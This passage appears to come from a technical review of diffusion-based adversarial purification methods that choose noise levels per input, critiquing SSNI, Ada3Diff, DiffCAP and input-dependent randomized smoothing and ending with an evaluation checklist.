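The proposition itself is false as stated. Late in the noising process, the score of a fixed image x is close to −x at every timestep, so two late timesteps give almost the same score norm, however far apart they are.

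None of this affects the experiments, which are the evidence for using the score norm. Even a correct version of the analysis would concern one image scored at different timesteps, not how much noise an attacked image needs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the analysis leaves out how Gaussian noise interacts with adversarial perturbations, and they don't count it as a core contribution.

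### Estimating the distortion first

An earlier method, *Ada3Diff* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), measures the damage to the input more directly, though for three-dimensional shapes instead of images. It defends classifiers of point clouds, which are sets of points on the surface of an object such as a chair. An attacker shifts the points slightly to change the predicted class.

For each point, the method finds the ten nearest neighbours, fits a flat plane to the neighbourhood, and measures how far the point lies from the plane. It averages these distances to estimate the object's distortion. The estimate is small for a smooth, unattacked surface and rises when an attack scatters points off the surface. The method then divides the range of distortions found in clean objects into four parts and the maximum timestep into four levels. With a maximum of 20, an object gets 5, 10, 15 or 20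 steps, depending on which part its distortion falls into.

The estimate largely misses attacks that slide points along the surface, because they hardly change the distance to the plane. It also makes clean objects with sharp curves or two surfaces close together look distorted, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. If each of the four parts holds a quarter of the clean objects, one clean object in four gets the full 20 steps.

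The method also depends on an assumed attack, because Zhang and colleagues set the maximum timestep so that the added noise exceeds a predetermined attack budget. The distortion estimate only determines how much of that maximum to use.

The table shows part of their comparison with fixed timesteps, giving accuracies on the ModelNet40 dataset. Both methods purify each object over the same number of rounds. All the attacks in the table target only the classifier, and AOF distorts the objects the most.

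| Timestep | Unattacked | PGD | AOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 89.1% | 88.5% | 85.6% |
| Per-input, up to 10 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.7% |
| Fixed at 20 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 83.6% |
| Per-input, up to 20 | 88.4% | 87.6% | 85.4% |

The per-input rule does at least as well as a fixed timestep equal to its maximum, and clearly better when that maximum is 20. But a fixed timestep of 10 beats the per-input rule with a maximum of 20 in every column, and on the three other point-shifting attacks in the full comparison. Much of the apparent benefit of adapting the timestep may therefore come from using less noise on average.

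Zhang and colleagues prefer a maximum of 20 for a different reason, to resist attackers who know about the purifier. Under a BPDA attack, the per-input rule kept 72.8% accuracy, compared with 32.0% for the next best defence. The test didn't compare the rule with a fixed timestep, so it can't show whether adapting the timestep to each input helped.

### Adding noise until an embedding settles

DiffCAP, the method in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, sets the timestep without estimating the attack's size. It adds noise in increments of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 time scale, or 10 of 1,000 timesteps. After each increment, it computes the image's embedding, the list of numbers that a vision model such as CLIP uses to represent the image's content. When the cosine similarity between this embedding and the previous one reaches 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise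 and starts denoising.

The idea is that an attacked image sits in an unstable spot, where a little noise moves the embedding a long way, and that the embedding settles once the noise has overwhelmed the perturbation. The paper supports this with a bound on the expected change in the embedding between times t and t + δ, which is of order

L · δ · β(t) / σ(t)

Here δ is the size of the increment, not a perturbation, and L limits how fast the embedding can change as the image changes. The bound falls as t grows, so the embedding should eventually settle, but the fall is very slow at first. On the linear schedule, with pixels from −1 to 1, β/σ is 6.7 at step 10 and 6.1 at step 100, a drop of 8%. Most DiffCAP runs stop within that range, so the stopping point must depend mainly on how the vision model responds to noise, which the theorem takes as given. The bound would also hold for a clean image,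 and it doesn't show whether the embedding has settled on a correct or wrong value.

The threshold depends on an assumption about the attack. To set it, a defender takes clean images and attacked versions of them (the paper uses 100 pairs), adds noise to both, and records the similarities between successive embeddings. Once the similarities for the clean and attacked images look like samples from the same distribution, the defender uses the average for the clean images as the threshold. Stronger attacks would probably need more noise to reach that point and so give a different threshold. This calibration takes only about 3.4 seconds and replaces tuning t*, but the defender still has to supply examples of the attack.

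DiffCAP did better than DiffPure in tests on image captioning, scored with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. With the OpenFlamingo model on the COCO dataset, DiffCAP scored 81.4 on clean images and 78.4 under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, compared with 74.9 and 72.3 for DiffPure, and 79.7 and 1.1 without a defence. The difference between DiffCAP and DiffPure was larger on questions about text in photographs, where fine detail matters most. On clean images, the LLaVA model answered 37.1% of these questions correctly without a defence, 28.3% with DiffCAP and 20.9% with DiffPure.

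These attacks were designed without regard to the purifier, and they barely affected DiffPure. Its accuracy on the text questions was slightly higher on attacked images (22.2%) than on clean ones. So DiffPure's problem in these tests was too much noise, and a smaller shared timestep might have closed much of the gap. The paper plots DiffCAP's stopping times against a DiffPure setting of 0.075, which it gives as the tuned value for ℓ∞ attacks. That is probably the swapped value from DiffPure's text.

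The DiffCAP paper also tests attackers who know the defence, at 8/255. With OpenFlamingo on COCO, the score fell from 92.4 on clean images to 79.9 under BPDA and 83.4 under BPDA+EOT. The higher score under BPDA+EOT is odd, because EOT averages over the defence's noise and should make the attack stronger. BPDA is also a poor attack on diffusion purifiers in general, and the paper reports no attack that backpropagates through the denoising. The speed advantage is more certain. DiffCAP took about 1.1 seconds per image and DiffPure 2.3, because each denoising step DiffCAP avoids saves more time than the roughly ten milliseconds it takes to check an embedding.

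### Learning the noise for each input

A defence can also keep the timestep fixed and adapt the noise to each input. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that check whether a recording comes from a particular person. A trained network takes the whole recording as input and predicts a noise pattern that should help the verifier. The defence mixes this pattern with random noise, adds the mixture at step 1 of a 50-step schedule, and normally skips the denoising. Its assumption about the attack comes from the training data, which consists of ℓ2 PGD attacks of a fixed budget on one verifier, although the defence also worked against other attacks and with three other verifiers.

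Bai and colleagues also ran SSNI on audio, a rare outside test of the method. They added it to AudioPure, a version of DiffPure for sound, and measured the equal error rate (lower is better), which is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common.

| Defence | Unattacked | ℓ2 PGD | ℓ∞ PGD | Seconds per second of audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioPure, fixed step | 2.90% | 3.48% | 3.42% | 0.05 |
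| AudioPure with SSNI | 2.95% | 3.63% | 3.68% | 1.09 |

SSNI made the defence about twenty times slower and did not lower the error rate in any of these tests. When Bai and colleagues combined SSNI with their own noise predictor, the combination was occasionally the best setting but did not consistently beat a fixed step of 1 or 2. These results are evidence against SSNI as a general method, but weaker evidence against using it on images. AudioPure's fixed setting was already a single step, so a per-input rule could hardly reduce the noise on clean recordings any further. Most of SSNI's gain on CIFAR-10 came from reducing the noise on clean images.

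## Testing a timestep that depends on the input

Choosing the timestep for each input lets an attacker influence how much noise the defence adds, which is impossible with a shared timestep. For example, if the defence adds little noise to images that look clean, an attacker can search for a perturbation that fools the classifier and also makes the image look clean.

To reduce the timestep in SSNI, the attacker would have to lower the score norm. With t* = 100 and no bias term, lowering the norm from 40 units above the clean average to the average would cut the timestep from 88 to 50.

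Nobody has measured how much this would reduce robustness, but the ImageNet sweep in *DiffAttack* allows a rough estimate. With t* = 150, SSNI's sigmoid assigns an average clean image step 75. In the sweep, robust accuracy was about 4 points lower at step 100 than at step 150, and about 16 points lower at step 50, so moving attacked images from step 150 to step 75 might lower it by between 4 and 16 points. This estimate assumes that lowering the norm uses none of the attacker's perturbation budget, but a real attacker has to do it within that budget.

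### How the authors attacked SSNI

Sun and colleagues adapted PGD+EOT to their defence. At each attack step, they compute the timestep from the current attacked image, average the loss gradient over 20 noise draws at that timestep, and update the image. They keep the timestep calculation outside the averaging loop because this saves computation and the purifier's noise hardly affects the score norm.

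That choice is reasonable for SSNI, which measures the image before adding any noise. It would be wrong for DiffCAP, because DiffCAP's stopping time depends on the noise draw. An attack on DiffCAP therefore has to average over stopping times too.

Recomputing the timestep means that the attacker always works against the amount of noise the defence would really use. But the attack's objective is only to cause a wrong label, with no term that rewards a lower score norm. Whether the attacker even sees the effect of the norm depends on how the code computes the gradient. For a loss L, the full gradient is

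dL/dx = ∂L/∂x + (∂L/∂t) · ∇t(x)

The term ∂L/∂x describes how changing the image affects the loss at a fixed timestep, and the other term describes the effect of changing the timestep. The formula in the SSNI paper, read literally, includes both. But the algorithm computes t(x) on a separate line, and the paper doesn't state whether gradients pass through it. The README of the code release, tmlr-group's *SSNI*, doesn't clarify this either. Its example commands set a maximum timestep for the attack but include no option for the timestep rule.

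Even code that tries to include the second term may lose it, because a stepwise denoiser needs a whole number of steps and rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The sigmoid also flattens at high norms. With t* = 100, changing the norm by one unit changes the timestep by 1.25 steps in the middle of the curve but only about 0.2 at step 95, so an attacker who starts with a high norm gets little indication that lowering it would help. The BPDA version of the attack certainly omits the second term, because BPDA ignores the purifier's gradient.

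The published test is therefore good evidence that SSNI doesn't collapse under an ordinary attack that keeps track of the timestep. The scores already include the effect of any accidental lowering of the norm. But the test doesn't rule out a much better attack that lowers the norm on purpose. The results also omit the timesteps that attacked images received, which would have shown whether the attack was already lowering those timesteps.

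The settings for the ImageNet test are also uncertain. The paper gives 20 attack steps and a DiffPure timestep of 150, but the README's example uses 200 attack steps and a timestep of 200. The paper's attack was limited to ten denoising steps per gradient, which may have weakened it.

### What happened to detectors

A rule that adds more noise to suspicious images contains a detector of adversarial inputs, and detectors have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods from seven papers. Many of them missed attacks that were not designed to avoid detection, and all ten failed when the attacker used an objective that accounted for the detector. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties these methods tested for were not intrinsic to adversarial images, as researchers had believed.

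The score norm may be another such property. *Adversarial Purification with Score-Based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) plots histograms of the norm for natural, attacked and purified images. SSNI builds on its finding that the norm can be used to distinguish natural images from attacked ones, but the histograms describe only the attacks used to make them. The paper's strongest tests assumed an attacker who knew the purifier's exact step sizes, which is different from an attacker who tries to change them.

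The comparison with detectors makes SSNI look a little weaker than it is, because an attack that fools SSNI only reduces the noise, while one that fools a detector usually defeats it completely. With the sigmoid, an image that looks like an average clean one still gets half the shared timestep, though the linear function doesn't offer this protection. A defender can limit the damage by setting a minimum timestep, but this reduces standard accuracy to some extent.

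### Separating adaptation from the amount of noise

If a per-input rule still scores better than the shared timestep under a proper attack, the improvement might come from giving each image a suitable amount of noise, or from using more or less noise overall. SSNI's bias term b shows how large the effect of changing the overall noise level can be.

Raising b in the sigmoid multiplies every timestep by the same factor. With t* = 100, going from b = 0 to b = 30 gives every image 30% more steps. Robust accuracy rises, even though the rule doesn't get better at distinguishing between images. The table shows Sun and colleagues' results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under PGD+EOT at 8/255, along with the timestep an average clean image would get if t* were 100.

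| b | Step for an average clean image | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 94.34 ± 1.43% | 55.27 ± 0.75% |
| 10 | 55 | 93.17 ± 1.05% | 57.03 ± 0.54% |
| 25 | 62.5 | 92.10 ± 1.03% | 58.24 ± 1.22% |
| 30 | 65 | 92.97 ± 0.37% | 59.18 ± 1.65% |

(The published figures for b = 15 and b = 20 are identical down to the error bars, so one pair is probably a copying mistake.)

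Robust accuracy rises by 3.9 points, well outside the variation between runs. Standard accuracy falls by 1.4 points, though this change is less certain. Sun and colleagues conclude that the choice of b doesn't significantly affect performance. That is hard to accept because the 3.9-point rise is larger than SSNI's robust gain over a shared timestep, which was less than a point for both DiffPure and the gradual schedule.

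The paper doesn't name the purifier used for these rows. The scores are closest to those of the gradual schedule, which had 56.05% robust accuracy without SSNI. If that is the purifier, SSNI was slightly less robust than the shared setting at b = 0 and more robust with the extra noise. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 39.33% at b = 0 to 43.88% at b = 50, then fell to 40.05% at b = 150. The gradual schedule had 42.45% there without SSNI, so SSNI may also have needed the extra noise to improve on the shared setting.

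A defender can separate the two effects with two controls. One replaces the per-input timesteps with their mean, applied to every image. The other keeps exactly the same timesteps but shuffles them among the images, so that an image's timestep no longer has anything to do with its content. The gain over the shared mean then splits into two parts:

per-input − shared mean = (per-input − shuffled) + (shuffled − shared mean)

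The first bracketed term is the defender's gain from matching timesteps to images. The other term comes from the spread of the timesteps alone and can easily be negative. When Nie and colleagues drew DiffPure's timestep at random between 0.075 and 0.125, standard accuracy was a point lower than at a fixed 0.1. A per-input rule that is only as accurate as using the mean timestep for every image may therefore still be useful, because it has offset the loss in accuracy from the spread.

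A working rule gives attacked images more noise than clean ones, so its mean timestep differs between the two groups. If the mean is 50 for clean images and 80 for attacked ones, the defender should test each value as a shared timestep for all images. The rule gains by distinguishing clean images from attacked ones if step 50 matches its standard accuracy but has lower robust accuracy, and step 80 matches its robust accuracy but has lower standard accuracy. Shuffling timesteps among the clean images, and separately among the attacked ones, shows whether the rule also picks the right amount of noise for individual images.

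Each control needs its own attack from scratch. In the shuffled version, every image should keep its assigned timestep throughout, and the attacker should know it. Otherwise an unpredictable timestep could itself add some robustness.

SSNI's published ablations include neither control. They vary the temperature τ, the bias, the denoiser, the score norm and the classifier. For point clouds, Ada3Diff's results include a comparison close to a matched mean. A fixed timestep of 10 beat its rule, which averages 12.5 on clean objects if each of the four levels covers a quarter of them. The match is rougher for attacked objects, which probably got more than 12.5 steps on average.

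A proper matched-mean control exists for randomized smoothing, which derives a guaranteed radius from a classifier's majority vote over noisy copies of an input. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) tested a noise level σ that varies with the image on CIFAR-10. The varying σ gave higher certified accuracy than constants of 0.12 and 0.25, but it was also about 5% larger on average. Raising the constants to 0.126 and 0.263 to match removed the advantage. Standard accuracy was also practically the same, at 85.2% and 85.3% for the smaller noise level and 78.0% for both methods at the larger one.

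So 5% more noise was enough to explain the apparent benefit of adapting to the input. This doesn't show that every per-input rule would fail such a test, because the certificate limited the tested rule to small changes in σ.

### Why the smoothing certificate fails when σ varies

The usual certificate guarantees a radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the probability of the top label under noise. Its proof assumes that the clean and attacked images get noise with the same σ. If the defence chooses σ based on the image, the attacked image may get a different value, and the guarantee no longer follows. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same concern about more recent methods.

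Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in two dimensions. A classifier returns class 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 elsewhere. An earlier method by Alfarra and colleagues picks, for each input, the σ that gives the largest certified radius. For a point 50 units from the origin, the radius keeps growing with σ, so the method can return a certified radius well above 50. The origin lies inside that supposedly safe region, but if the search there starts at σ = 0.25, it ends at a smaller value, and the smoothed classifier returns class 1.

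In high dimensions, even a small change in σ can break the guarantee. Gaussian noise on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55σ, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. Reducing σ by 5% shortens the noise by about 2.8σ, or four standard deviations. A classifier could return "dog" when a noisy copy lies far from the original image and "cat" when it lies closer. With the boundary halfway between the two typical distances, it would return "dog" about 97% of the time at the original σ and "cat" about 97% of the time at the smaller one. An attacker could then change the prediction while barely changing the image, as long as the change triggered the smaller σ.

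No sensible classifier works like this, but the certificate has to hold for every classifier with the same p. Súkeník and colleagues prove that the worst case has exactly this shape. With equal σ, the worst classifier has a flat boundary. With unequal σ, its boundary is a sphere. They derive how far σ may fall, from σ₀ at the clean image to σ₁ at the attacked one, before certification becomes impossible. The limit is approximately

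σ₁/σ₀ ≥ 1 − √(log(1/(1 − p)) / N)

where N is the number of pixel values. The permitted change shrinks with the square root of N, as their exact thresholds show.

| Dataset | Pixel values | Smallest σ₁/σ₀, p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet (256 × 256) | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

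On ImageNet, a drop in σ of less than 1% is enough to lose the certificate. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Certifying a useful radius, rather than one near zero, usually requires σ to change even less.

### How to restore the certificate

Súkeník and colleagues restore the guarantee by limiting how fast σ can change:

|log σ(x₀) − log σ(x₁)| ≤ r · ‖x₀ − x₁‖

With r = 0.01, a perturbation of length 1 can change σ by only about 1%. The defender calculates the certified radius using the worst σ that this limit allows at each distance. The rule sets σ from an image's average distance to its 20 nearest training images, which changes slowly enough to keep σ within the limit.

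The permitted difference in σ between two typical test images shrinks with the square root of N, even though larger images are further apart. Larger images also need a larger σ to certify proportionally larger perturbations, which tightens the limit on r. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that the restricted method brought no notable improvement in certified accuracy over constant σ.

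A newer approach keeps σ exactly constant near each image and lets it vary freely further away. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, first use a smoothed classifier to choose σ from a short list, and then use a second one to label the image with that σ. Both remove the added noise with a single step of a diffusion model. If the choice of σ is certified within a radius R_σ and the label within R_c, the final radius is

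R = min(R_σ, R_c)

Within radius R_σ, every attacked version of the image gets the same σ, so the ordinary certificate applies. An image with R_σ = 0.4 and R_c = 0.9 is guaranteed only up to 0.4, because a larger perturbation might change its σ.

On CIFAR-10, the method improved certified accuracy by a relative 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over earlier input-dependent methods at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, respectively. It needed about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. Adapting the noise to the image can help if the defender protects the choice of noise as carefully as the label.

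*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) protects the choice differently. It starts from pure noise and uses the input to guide the denoising over several steps. Each step can depend on the results of earlier ones, but the method limits in advance how much the whole process can depend on the input. An attacker may affect how much each step depends on the input but can't raise the overall limit.

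The two aims conflict because SSNI works by changing the timestep when an attacker perturbs the image, whereas the certified methods restrict that change. Those methods adapt to differences between images, such as how much noise each can take, but are designed not to react to the attack. None of this proves that SSNI is easy to attack, since it isn't presented as a certified defense.

### A checklist for per-input methods

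Before relying on a per-input timestep, a defender should check the following:

- Does the attack recompute the timestep at every step, and average over it if the rule is random?
- Does at least one attack try to lower the timestep as well as change the label, with a smooth substitute for any rounding or threshold in the gradient?
- Which timesteps did clean and attacked images actually receive, and how robust is the defence with every image at the lowest of them?
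- Does the rule beat a shared timestep with the same mean, and the same timesteps shuffled among the images, when each version faces its own attack?
- Did the authors tune the shared timestep as thoroughly as the rule's own settings, such as b and τ, and on different images from those used for the final scores?
- If the method claims a certified radius, does the proof allow for σ changing inside that radius?
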